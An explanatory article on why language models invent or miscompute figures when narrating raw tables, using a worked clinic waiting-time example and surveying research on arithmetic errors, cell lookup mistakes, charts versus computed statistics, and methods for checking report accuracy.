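# Why language models invent figures when they narrate raw tables, and whether charts or computed statistics reduce it

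## The task, the kinds of error and a worked example

Data-to-text generation means writing prose that describes structured data, such as a table, a set of database records or a network of linked facts. Researchers have worked on it for decades, and standard examples include weather reports from sensor readings and match reports from score sheets. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (Eida, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional systems as pipelines that selected the content, planned the sentences and then put them into words. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, does all of this at once from a prompt. Its prose is fluent but not always faithful to the table. *Thesis Proposal* (Onderková, 2026) reports that high-stakes fields still rely on rules and templates for that reason.

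A language model asked to write a report from a raw dataset often states numbers, trends or explanations that the data do not contain. One proposed remedy is to have software do the calculations first and give the model the results, which may be a chart or a short table of statistics. To judge this remedy, readers need to know what counts as a false statement about a table and exactly what the model received before it wrote.

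### Waits at two clinics

Suppose that a health service has recorded how long twelve patients waited, six at each of two clinics.

| Clinic | Waits (minutes) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 14, 15, 15, 18, 46 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 24 | 21 | 20.5 |

The mean is the sum divided by the number of patients. The median is the middle of the sorted values, or with six patients, the point halfway between the third and fourth. At B, the mean and median are nearly equal. At A, one 46-minute wait raises the mean to five minutes above the median. The other five patients waited an average of 14.8 minutes.

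Here are four sentences that a model might write about these figures:

- A averaged 20 minutes.
- A averaged 17 minutes.
- The typical patient waited longer at B.
- Waits at A rose after staff cuts.

"A averaged 20 minutes" is true, but confirming it requires a calculation. Clinic A's six waits sum to 120 minutes, and 120 divided by 6 is 20. A crude checker that searched the table of waits for the number 20 would find it twice in clinic B's row and accept the sentence, even though those entries are unrelated to A's average.

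"A averaged 17 minutes" is false by the same arithmetic. Neither the median nor the mean without the 46-minute wait comes to 17. In real cases, the stated figure can be closer to the correct one. In *DataNarrative* (2024), a paper on generating illustrated stories from data, the small model Llama 3 8B wrote that presidents averaged 55% approval in their third year, when the table's average was 53.8%. The paper counts this as a factual error, though a checker with a looser tolerance might accept it as rounding.

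"The typical patient waited longer at B" contains no number, but a reader can check it after deciding what "typical" means. If it refers to the median, the sentence is true, because the median wait is five and a half minutes longer at B. The mean is also longer at B, by one minute. A count supports the sentence too. Eida and colleagues treat "most R are S" as true when more than half of the rows in R also belong to S. Five of the six patients at A waited less than 19 minutes, the shortest wait at B, so most patients at A waited less than anybody at B. For other sentences, the choice of measure matters more. "Waits were about the same at A and B" is defensible by the means but plainly wrong by the medians. Onderková argues that unstated assumptions of this kind confound the evaluation of faithfulness.

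Nobody can confirm "Waits at A rose after staff cuts" from the table's twelve numbers, because the table has no dates and no column for staffing. The sentence may still be true, and someone with the clinic's rota and last year's records could perhaps confirm it.

### Contradicted, unsupported, incomplete

Faithfulness is the degree to which a text's claims are supported by its input, whether or not the input is accurate. A contradicted claim, such as the average of 17 minutes, conflicts with the supplied data. An unsupported claim, such as the rise after staff cuts, can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the data. The claim error rate is the share of checkable claims in a text that are contradicted or unsupported. A claim is checkable if it is definite enough to compare with the data.

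Much of the literature calls both failures hallucination. A hallucination is "intrinsic" if the text contradicts its source and "extrinsic" if the source neither supports nor contradicts the text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) applied these terms to summaries of documents. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, also apply them to tables, using a basketball example in which the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. Reporting the record as 18-4 is an intrinsic hallucination. The claim that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic, because the table does not list results in order.

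The plainer words are safer because the technical ones are no longer used consistently. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with reality. By that definition, the sentence about staff cuts might not be a hallucination if the cuts had really happened, even though the table doesn't mention them. Definitions of "hallucination" itself also vary. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They favour a strict version of that definition, which excludes answers in which the model expresses uncertainty. A draft that said waits at A "may have risen, perhaps because of staff cuts" would arguably not count as a hallucination under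 their definition, but it would still give the reader an unsupported explanation.

Checking where a statement's parts come from is also a weaker test than checking whether the statement is true. Eida and colleagues score the two separately, as grounding (the statement refers only to things in the table) and accuracy (the statement is true of the table). In their test, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% on grounding and less than 50% on accuracy. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (Ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues, 2023) includes an older example of how this can happen, a machine-written summary of a survey on road rage. The summary states that 4% of drivers had been on the receiving end of a rude gesture. In the survey, 4% is the figure for drivers who left their vehicles to confront someone, and the figure for gestures is 53%, so the statement is false even though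 all its parts come from the data. The summary also states that the survey took place online, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

A true sentence may still mislead. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) instructs a language model to label errors in generated text as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. "Incorrect" corresponds to a contradicted claim and "not checkable" to an unsupported one. "A averaged 20 minutes" might well be labelled "misleading", because five of the six patients at A waited 18 minutes or less. An error count that includes this label will therefore tend to be higher than one limited to false and unsupported claims.

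Omission is a different kind of error. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) classifies errors by how the output logically relates to the input. Suppose the input gives the temperature as above 22 degrees. "Above 21" follows from the input but loses information, so it is an omission. "Above 23" is a stronger claim than the input and "below 25" is logically independent of it, so the input supports neither. "Below 22" contradicts it. By the same logic, "A averaged 20 minutes" omits a great deal, because a reader can't recover the six waits from their mean. But a summary is supposed to leave things out, and van Deemter grants that the completeness requirement has to change when the task is to summarise.

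Some researchers count omissions as hallucinations. *ChartInsighter* (2025) lists ten types of hallucination in model-written summaries of time-series charts, and "detail omission" is among the most common. A total that includes omissions cannot be compared with a claim error rate. The annotators in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (2023) counted factual errors, hallucination errors and information misses separately, so readers can exclude the misses.

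Faithfulness also differs from truth about the world. Suppose a receptionist typed 46 for a patient who had waited 16 minutes. The real mean at A was then 15 minutes, so "A averaged 20 minutes" is faithful to the table but wrong about the clinic. Better arithmetic would not help, because the error is in the data. The opposite case appears in *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), where the supplied text puts the founding of Google in 2001 and a model answers 1998. That answer is correct but unfaithful to the input. The model had learned the right date in training, but it is unlikely to have learned the waiting times at a particular clinic.

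### What the model receives

Experiments in this field give the model data in different forms. One form is raw rows, which are the dataset's individual records pasted into the prompt as text. For the clinics, these are twelve lines, each with a letter and a number, and the model has to do any calculation itself.

A picture of a table shows the same digits as the text, but only a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) can use it. Unlike a chart, it contains nothing that software has calculated or drawn to scale. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) put 700 questions to such models, supplying each table once as text and once as an image. With tables in HTML, the markup language of web pages, Gemma 3 27B answered 53.4% correctly from the text and 46.1% from the image. InternVL3.5 14B did slightly better from the image, and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model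 in the comparison, scored between 65% and 66% either way. These scores are for answering questions, so they do not measure how many false claims the same models would put into a report. *RealHiTBench* (2025) also found that images of very large tables either cut off part of the data or came out blurred.

A rendered chart is an image of a plot that software draws from the data. For the clinics, the natural choice is a distribution plot, such as a histogram, dot plot or box plot, which shows how values are spread. In a dot plot of the waits, five of A's dots lie to the left of every dot for B, and the sixth lies far to the right. A model can compare the typical patients by position, without adding anything up, but it cannot read off the exact mean unless someone has marked it.

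Computed statistics are counts, means, medians and similar figures that software calculates before the model sees them. The last two columns of the clinic table are an example. *MIND* (2026), a dashboard that summarises patient data for mental health clinicians, also inserts its extracted facts into prepared sentences so that the model cannot alter them by rewording.

Finally, the model may analyse the data by running code. It writes a short program or calls an existing one, which runs on the table and returns the result. The arithmetic is exact, but the model still chooses what to calculate, whereas with computed statistics a person or a fixed procedure chooses beforehand. Code that averages the waits at A will return 20, however poorly 20 describes the typical patient. *MIND* also provides a tool of this kind, a ready-made script that fetches exact values on demand, along with the raw file.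 This combination makes it hard to attribute an improvement to any one form of input.

### The proposed remedy and the two questions it raises

The remedy is to replace or supplement the raw rows with a rendered chart or computed statistics. In the clinic example, a model that reads a printed mean of 20 does not have to calculate it and risk an error, and a dot plot makes the 46-minute wait conspicuous. However, neither gives any information about staff cuts, and models also make unsupported claims when given charts. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made and interpreted charts with chatbots, recorded 12 insights from ChatGPT, 13 from Claude and 4 from Gemini that did not come from the visualization. Claude also reported 719 films for a dataset that had 709.

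Evidence that a model understands data better with a new input does not show that it makes fewer false claims. Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025), in *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 to describe synthetic datasets, and both models identified clusters, curves and outliers more often when they also received a scatterplot. A response counted as a success if it named the right pattern. For the curved data, the test was a search for words such as "parabola", so a response could pass and still contain an invented average. Most experiments with charts share this limitation, since they measured whether a model identified something and did not count the false statements in its prose.

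The number of false claims can also fall because the model makes fewer claims overall. Suppose it writes ten checkable statements from raw rows, four of them false, and five from a chart, two of them false. The number of false claims has halved, but the claim error rate is 40% in both cases. Li and colleagues found some sign of this. GPT-4.1 and Claude both wrote their shortest responses when they saw only the chart. GPT-4.1 used terms for summary statistics, such as the mean, the range and the variance, about twice as often when it saw only the data as when it saw only the chart, and for Claude the ratio reached ten.

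A model's summary can also contain less information without being shorter. *Vital Insight* (2024), which describes a tool for experts who study personal tracking data, compared a model's summaries of people's days with summaries by experts. Only 5 of the model's 235 facts were wrong and another 15 were unclear. But where an expert might write that someone came home "around 7pm", the model might write "later in the evening". Vague sentences are hard to contradict. "Waits differed between the clinics" would pass any check, but a manager would learn almost nothing from it.

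## How a model comes to invent figures when it reads raw rows

In a prompt, the clinic table is a string of characters. A script writes out the twelve records, perhaps one per line from "A, 12" to "B, 24", and a person adds an instruction such as "write a short report on waiting times". The string doesn't have columns as a spreadsheet does, so the model has to work out from commas, line breaks and headings that the 46 belongs to clinic A and stands for minutes.

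A program called a tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the likely tokens to the text, and repeats the calculation. Suppose the draft has reached "patients at clinic A waited an average of". A number is by far the most likely continuation, and 20 does not appear in A's rows. Unless the model has already written out the sum or run some code, it has to arrive at the figure in the single pass of calculation that produces the next token. It will produce a number whether or not that pass calculated anything like an average.

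### Six ways to average clinic A

Models do better when they write out the steps, though any step can still go wrong. To average clinic A's six values, a model would write the running totals 12, 26, 41, 56, 74 and 120, then divide 120 by six.

| What happens | Calculation | Stated mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 120 ÷ 6 | 20 |
| The model skips the 18 | 102 ÷ 6 | 17 |
| It counts a 15 three times instead of twice | 135 ÷ 6 | 22.5 |
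| It loses the carry in 74 + 46 | 110 ÷ 6 | 18.3 |
| It stops before the 46 | 74 ÷ 5 | 14.8 |
| It runs on into clinic B's first row | 139 ÷ 7 | 19.9 |

All of these are believable waiting times. Leaving out the 18 but still dividing by six gives exactly 17, the false average in the earlier example. Continuing into clinic B's rows gives 19.9, which a report would probably round to 20, the correct average, despite the faulty calculation.

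*Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a study of how language models learn arithmetic, describes a model that added eight small numbers in one go and got 32 instead of 28. Another time, the model wrote down the right nine terms but counted a 48 once too often as it added them one by one. *ASTRA* (2026), which proposes a system for answering questions about complex tables, includes a case where the model found all 14 values it needed but added them up to 48,154 instead of about 51,596. The average was therefore about 7% too low, and a reader of the finished sentence would have had no reason to suspect an error.

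### Digits, tokens and carrying

Tokenizers do not always split numbers by place value. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45, while the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 takes one digit at a time. With GPT-5's grouping, the token 123 can stand for 12,300 in one row of a table and for 123 in the next. Commas help because they make the groups line up from the right, so 12,345 splits at the comma into 12 and 345. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding commas to the same addition problems raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

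Writing numbers from left to right also makes arithmetic harder for a model. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 16 + 56. A person adds the units first and carries a one. A model has to write the 7 of 72 before the 2, so it must already have accounted for the carry.

Without tools or written steps, models from 2024 did well with short whole numbers but with little else. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o's accuracy at adding whole numbers fell from nearly 100% for the shortest to about 15% for the longest. For decimals, it fell from 90% to under 5%. With fractions and scientific notation, even the better models averaged below 20% on the shortest problems.

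Bie and colleagues asked several models for just the answers to 100 additions at each length from 1 to 100 digits, then compared the wrong answers with the right ones. Two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment, the model adds the two numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways by a few places. In a "close carry" error, the model carries when the digits of a column add up to exactly 9, or fails to carry when they add up to exactly 10, as with the lost carry in 74 + 46, where 4 and 6 make 10.

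Close carry errors are roughly independent of each other. If each column with a close carry goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 86% when p is 1% and n is 15. These errors also tend to leave most of the digits intact, so the wrong total resembles the right one.

Much of this no longer applies to the strongest models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested models on four-digit multiplication with no visible working, and GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right. Current models do better still when they can write out the steps. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 long sums and products. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All their errors came on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, far longer than any number in a report on waiting times.

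In the same comparison, Qwen3.5-27B solved 121 problems, but the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B solved at most 23. An organisation that keeps patient data on its own machines may well use a model roughly that small. Written reasoning also uses more tokens and can lower accuracy. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, ran Gemini 3 with minimal and with high reasoning on a set of basic number tasks. On numbers longer than the usual range, high reasoning raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% but used 21 times as many tokens per request. On numbers of ordinary length, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 86.4%. Someone who generates thousands of short reports therefore has a reason to turn the reasoning down.

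### Long tables and wrong cells

When a model averages a column of 5,000 wait times, each addition is trivial, unlike adding two 1,000-digit numbers. The difficulty is that the model has to find every value that belongs in the total and use it exactly once.

In 2024, language models could barely count or average values in raw rows. Li, Chen and colleagues built NumericBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about lists of numbers, share prices and weather records, such as how many days a share closed above its opening price. Each question had eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. On the questions that required counting or averaging, GPT-4o scored 11.6% for number lists, 17.4% for shares and 16.5% for weather, while three undergraduates got everything right. Adding irrelevant columns made most models less accurate.

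Newer models have improved unevenly. When Ni ran part of the same benchmark on lists of 100 numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Gemini 3 between 66% and 69%, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 33.9%. These figures call for caution because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7% on school-level word problems in the same survey, which is low enough to suggest that the scoring rejected some correct answers for their format.

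Accuracy falls well before a table becomes too large for the prompt. *RUST-BENCH* (2025) grouped tables by size, from 10,000 to 85,000 tokens, and found that accuracy declined steadily as tables grew for GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The drop was steepest beyond roughly 35,000 to 50,000 tokens, although models of that generation typically accept 128,000 or more. In *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025), every type of system also had difficulty with tables of more than 20 columns.

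The types of error change with table size. In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) took 200 wrong answers from each of three size groups and recorded the first fault in each answer. On tables below 4,000 tokens, perhaps a thousand rows as short as the clinic's, 24% of the failures were calculation errors and 17% were failures to find the relevant cells. On longer tables that still fitted into the prompt, the shares were 28% and 26%. In both groups, the most common fault was taking a question about one column or value to refer to another. When the model read the whole table directly, accuracy fell fastest with length on questions that required aggregation or arithmetic, and a summary report consists largely of answers to such questions. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

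Some evidence suggests that frontier models still have this difficulty. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a model has to classify many separate items in a long text and then count or compare the results. The frontier models of the time struggled even at moderate lengths. A year later, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) still reported that frontier models had not saturated the benchmark. But the newest frontier model it tested was GPT-5.4, and several stronger models have appeared since.

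Models can look up the wrong value even in a short table. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, counted data referencing errors, in which a response cites a value that is not in the table, takes one from the wrong row or column, or omits a row that the task required. On questions about Wikipedia tables, 14% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained at least one such error. The rate was 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b, the best of the nine models, and 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. An instruction not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything lowered Qwen3-8B's rate only to 12.5%. Errors also persisted when models reasoned, because a model that had miscopied a value often kept relying on its own text instead of returning to the table.

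Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's responses with such an error still reached the right answer, much as the average that mistakenly includes data from clinic B still rounds to 20. Accuracy scores therefore miss many of these errors, and a report might well print the wrong intermediate values. When Yang, Zhu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe tables in prose, 18.5% of the descriptions contained a referencing error. This figure counts descriptions rather than individual claims, and it treats omitted rows as errors, so it is not the share of claims that were wrong.

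The strongest model in these tests had only 20 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), but larger models make lookup errors too. In *MMTU* (2025), a broad benchmark of table tasks, more than a quarter of the errors made by o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, came from mixing up row or column positions.

### Tables that are hard to read

Some lookups fail because the table is badly laid out. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) traced errors in generated sentences to their source Wikipedia tables. The study used tables about politics from ToTTo, a dataset that pairs highlighted table cells with one-sentence descriptions.

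Reiter, in *Well structured input data helps LLMs*, illustrates the idea with a table of the 2014 US Senate elections. A single cell listed the names, parties and vote shares of all four candidates in Alaska. Dan Sullivan had 48.0%, Mark Begich 45.8% and the third candidate 3.7%. The small model T5-base wrote that Sullivan had defeated Begich by 45.8% to 3.7%, giving each man the share of the candidate listed after him. Llama 2 7B used nothing from the cell and wrote a general account of the election, including a 54–46 Senate majority that was not in the table. When the researchers put names, parties and percentages in separate columns, both models reported the shares correctly.

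Other repairs added cells that the dataset had failed to highlight, replaced a bare plus-or-minus sign in a heading with words, or cut long tables to 20 rows. The researchers counted errors by hand before and after the repairs.

| Model | Tables | Errors before | Errors after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 210 | 134 | 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 95 | 41 | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 50 | 24 | 52% |
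| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 45 | 11 | 76% |

These large reductions overstate what layout alone can do. Some of the repairs also added missing information. The researchers chose the tables because a T5 model had already failed on them, so almost any change to the input might have removed some of those errors. The texts also became less complete, which can itself reduce errors, because a model that omits a candidate cannot misreport that candidate's votes. Among the 40 outputs of Llama 2 13B, the number that left out part of the input without making a factual error rose from four to eight.

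The study also tested an earlier generation of models, so its percentages should not be applied to current ones. A small comparison by Yang, Zhu and colleagues suggests that file format now matters rather little. Qwen3-8B's rate of referencing errors was 14.0% with tables in JSON, 14.3% in Markdown and 17.5% as comma-separated values. But all three formats keep each value in its own labelled place, so the comparison does not show what happens when four candidates share a cell. Reiter's advice to follow the ordinary rules of database design takes little effort to follow.

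### Sentences that call for a figure

The repairs hardly reduced one type of error, which Sundararajan and colleagues label "addition". The label covers words or phrases that depart from the input, which corresponds roughly to an unsupported claim. Llama 2 7B made five such errors both before and after the repairs, and Llama 2 13B went from seven to five. They had instructed the models in the prompts to use only the information in the table.

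Part of the explanation is that readers expect certain kinds of sentence to contain certain facts. A sentence about an election result, for example, normally gives the winner's share of the vote. For one table, the dataset's input named the winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, but omitted her 90% share. The only percentage in the input was her opponent's 7.54%. Llama 2 13B wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and that her opponent had received 22.38%, a number found nowhere in the table. When the input included Norton's share, the model reported both shares correctly. In another case, the input included two percentages from a Minnesota referendum without "yes" or "no" labels. T5-base reported that 53.84% of voters had approved the measure, on a turnout of 46.16%. In fact, 53.84% had voted against it and 46.16% had voted for it.

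A report on clinic waits has many places that call for a figure the twelve rows don't contain, such as the sentence after a heading like "Change since last year" or "Patient satisfaction". The model can write that the data are missing, but published reports usually have figures under such headings.

Training can directly teach a model to invent figures. To adapt a model to data-to-text generation, developers train it on tables paired with reference texts, making each reference text more probable given its table. Many reference texts contain details missing from their tables. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024) gives an example from a restaurant dataset in which the reference describes the restaurant as "reasonably priced", although the data include no price information. Because the model cannot derive the phrase from the input,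 it can only learn to make the phrase more probable for restaurants in general. If three in ten references in a dataset mention a price that their data lack, the model that fits those references best will also add a price about three times in ten.

Mahapatra and Garain trained twelve models, the largest being Llama 2 13B, on five datasets and found that this mismatch generally made the output less consistent with the facts. One model generated the claim that a place "comes in the moderate price range", which had no basis in the source.

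Today's general-purpose models mostly write reports from instructions alone, without such pairs. Their training text still includes many reports by people who knew more than their tables showed. An analyst who writes that waits rose after staff cuts, for example, has usually spoken to somebody at the clinic. Models probably pick up the form of such sentences without the knowledge behind them, but Mahapatra and Garain's experiment does not test this, since all their models were trained on the pairs.

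### When the data contradict what the model has learned

Training also gives a model expectations about content. Its training text includes a lot of writing about waiting rooms, so it treats a 20-minute wait as more probable than a 200-minute one before it reads any rows. When the model does not or cannot calculate a figure, such an expectation is an obvious source for the missing number. Researchers have tested the separate case where the input contains the figure but the expectation conflicts with it.

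In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) gave GPT-3.5 small sets of linked statements about people. Some sets were true, some were false because the names had been swapped, and some were about invented people and places. They found a significant connection between what the model had already learned about the data and the quality of its text.

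Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale and expected a clear effect. They took facts of local interest from the Czech and Slovak Wikipedias and made false and fictional versions by replacing names, dates and places with others of the same type. This gave 2,847 inputs of one to nine facts each. Nine open-weight models (ones anybody can download) put every input into words in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

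False inputs scored only 0.049 points lower than true ones, and fictional inputs 0.030 lower. For the two largest models, the averages were 4.92 for false inputs and 4.94 for true ones. Telling the models to treat the supplied facts as authoritative made almost no difference. Even the small gap may come from the judge, Kimi K3, rather than from the models that wrote the texts. When the researchers scored 648 of the texts, Kimi K3's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on true inputs but by only 0.16 on false ones, a bias larger than the gap itself. A different judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, scored false inputs 0.177 points lower than true ones. If the researchers had used only that judge, they would have reported a convincing conflict between memory and data.

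The study includes rare but serious errors that an average can hide. When one input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the historical date. When another gave 1848 as the release year of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, the same model rejected the date because it was earlier than Kryl's birth. The smaller models also made unsupported additions more often when the material was unfamiliar. Among the smallest models, these additions appeared in 3.6% of outputs when the model had classified the input as true and in 12.8% when it had classified it as fictional. For the largest models, the rate stayed below 1% throughout.

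So disbelief seems to be a minor cause of error when the task is to restate a few explicit facts. The experiment does not cover averages or trends, where the model has no printed figure to copy and a strong expectation can influence the answer more. The same conflict between expectation and data can arise when the input is a plot.

### What running code removes

When a model runs code, the program does the arithmetic, and it averages 5,000 waits as reliably as six. It cannot skip the 18 or lose a carry, and the way the tokenizer splits the numbers no longer affects the sum. Code therefore reduces invented figures caused by arithmetic or long tables more than those with other causes. In Bie and colleagues' addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code than without it. The remaining errors occurred when the model failed to run any code, or ran it and then miscopied the result into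 its answer.

Code does less to help a model choose the right data. Wang and colleagues studied systems that run programs to answer questions about tables too large to fit into the prompt. Misread columns and values caused 52% of the failures, and faults in selecting the data or running the program caused another 41%. These percentages don't measure how often the systems failed, but they show that a program can do the arithmetic correctly on the wrong column. In the clinic file, a column headed "time" might hold the wait, the length of the appointment or the hour of arrival.

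A model can also invent something the data lack when it uses code. *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for the reliability of data analysis, describes a task that called for the average "total score" and the percentages of high and low performers. The spreadsheet had no total score column, only scores on four dimensions. Because the range for high performance and the scale of the four scores both ended at 5, Gemini 3 Pro inferred that the total must be their mean. It created the column in code and reported an average of 3.16, with 16.16% high performers and 38.77% low performers. The code calculated these figures correctly, but from a total score that the model had made up. According to the benchmark, the model should have said that the total score and its formula were missing and asked for them.

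## How often reports written from tables contain false figures

An invented average looks like any other number in a report, so finding it requires comparing it with the source table. Researchers do this with database queries, human annotators or another language model. Each method misses some errors and flags some true statements.

### Checking a number with a query

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *T2R-bench*, built a benchmark for reports written from industrial tables. Its automatic check of numbers has four steps, shown here with a sentence about the clinics:

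1. A program splits the report into sentences and keeps those that contain digits, such as "A averaged 20 minutes".
2. A language model turns the sentence into a question, "What was the mean wait at clinic A, in minutes?", and the 20 becomes the answer to be tested.
3. Three models that specialise in code each try to compute the answer from the table.
4. If at least two of them agree, the program compares their result with the number in the report.

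*MM-ReportBench* (Lin and Tang, 2026) adapts this procedure for reports that include charts. Code models write queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and a number in the report passes if it is within 1% of the query's result. For clinic A, the query returns 20, so the check accepts anything from 19.8 to 20.2. It rejects 17 but would accept 19.9, even if the model calculated it by mistakenly including rows from clinic B.

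A checker with no tolerance rejects ordinary rounding. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), the model Qwen3 judged claims written from tables. Most of the claims it marked false differed from the data only by minor rounding, which the claims' writers had allowed on purpose. But a loose tolerance lets real errors through. Lin and Tang allow percentages to be off by two percentage points when they compare a report's text with its charts, so a sentence that reports 7% growth passes even if the chart shows 5%.

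The two benchmarks also treat unresolved claims differently. Zhang and colleagues discard a claim if the code models disagree or their code fails to run. Lin and Tang score the share of claims that at least two models confirm, so an unresolved claim lowers the score as much as a false one. A numerical accuracy of 60% in Lin and Tang's benchmark therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the numbers are wrong.

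This kind of check also covers only part of a report. It drops "Waits at A rose after staff cuts" before the second step because the sentence contains no digits. It keeps "After the staff cuts, waits at A averaged 20 minutes", but the question will probably be about the average, so the sentence will pass even though its explanation is unsupported.

### Checking statements without numbers

Code can check some sentences that contain no figures, if the words have a definite meaning. Eida and colleagues tested this with statements containing words such as "all", "most" and "no". GPT-5.5 made up 100 tables of 15 rows each, on subjects such as health care and retail. Four open-weight models each wrote 20 statements per table. The same model then wrote a short Python program to test each statement, using the column names but without seeing the values. The researchers ran the programs on the tables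 and also judged every statement themselves for 30 tables per model.

| Model | True by program, all tables | True by program, sample | True by human judgment, sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.3% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 87.3% | 89.0% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.8% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

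The programs and the people agreed on 91.2% of the statements. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the program had rejected a statement that people considered true. Some programs treated "most" as "all", so they would reject "most patients at A waited less than 19 minutes" because of the one patient who waited 46. Others rejected "X or Y" statements when only one half was false.

The checker's mistakes matter more as the writer improves. For gpt-oss-120b, the checking programs found an error rate of 5.7% in the sample, while people found 3.5%, so a good part of the apparent errors came from the checker. The comparison between models is also slightly unfair, because each model wrote its own checks and the weakest writer had the weakest checks. The pipeline also failed on some tables, so the accuracy figures cover only 78 to 95 of the 100 tables, depending on the model.

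### People and models as judges

Human annotators can assess any sentence, including explanations, and can catch misleading emphasis. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dusek, 2024), annotators read texts that Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr had written from newly collected data, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. More than 80% of the texts contained at least one error of meaning, according to both the annotators and an automatic measure based on GPT-4. Those models date from 2023. The largest models that Kochelka and colleagues tested in 2026 rarely added anything unsupported, though they only had to restate a few facts.

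However, people are slow and overlook things. Lin and Tang asked six business analysts to rate 100 reports, and the analysts' scores were about 3.5 points higher on average than the automatic ones. Lin and Tang think the automatic check probably catches subtle errors that people miss. Eida and colleagues' results suggest that the scores may also differ because automatic checks reject true statements.

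A model acting as judge is much cheaper and can check explanations as well as figures. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* uses such a model to label errors. But unless the judge runs code, it has to find the right cells and do the arithmetic itself, so it can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report.

Tests of these judges give mixed results:

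- *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A language model accepted 19 of the 53 claims (36%) that human labellers could not trace to the stated source. A separate rule-based checker did better in combination with the model: when both accepted a claim, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases.
- Kochelka and colleagues compared five judge set-ups with their own ratings of 108 texts that they had not used to tune the judges' instructions. The share of identical scores on the five-point scale ranged from 48% for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview to 71% for Kimi K3 and one version of GPT-5.6 Sol.
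- In *DataNarrative*, from 2024, human annotators agreed with the model judge on 67% of the stories, and with each other on 85%.

The judges in *DataNarrative* also only chose between two versions of a story, so their judgments don't show how many false figures either version contained. Both people and the model judge usually preferred the version whose writer had a second model checking its work. But some of the checked stories still contained false figures, including one that gave 42% where the table had 59%.

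### Similarity to a reference text

An older way to score generated text is to compare it with a person's description of the same table. BLEU, the best-known score of this kind, measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. If the person wrote "Patients at clinic A waited an average of 20 minutes", replacing 20 with 17 changes one word in ten and lowers the score only a little. The accurate "The mean wait at A was 20" scores much lower because it shares almost no word sequences with that description.

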